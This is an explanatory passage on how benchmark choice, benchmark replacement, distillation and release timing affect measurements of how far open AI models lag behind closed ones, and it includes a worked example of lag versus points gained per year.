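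The choice of tests can distort measured lag in other ways. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Open and closed models may both score near the maximum on an old test, which hides the gap between them. Replacing old tests can widen the measured gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had recently added.

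The lag between closed and open models can stay constant while the pace of progress changes. If open models always reach a score six months after closed ones, then when closed models speed up, open ones speed up six months later. This can happen because open developers use published methods and distillation from closed models, so restrictions could lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall about nine months behind if closed companies succeed in preventing distillation.

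When open and closed models improve at the same steady rate, the lag between them equals the gap in points divided by the points gained per year. Suppose closed models speed up from 10 points a year to 20, and open models eventually do the same. If the lag stays at six months, the gap widens from 5 points to 10. If the gap instead stays at 5 points, the lag halves to three months, although open models are no closer in ability. A shrinking lag can therefore result from faster progress at the frontier rather than from open models catching up.

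Raschka also measures lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Companies may have been using the model internally for months by then, so the lag behind the best models that exist may be longer than Raschka's figure.
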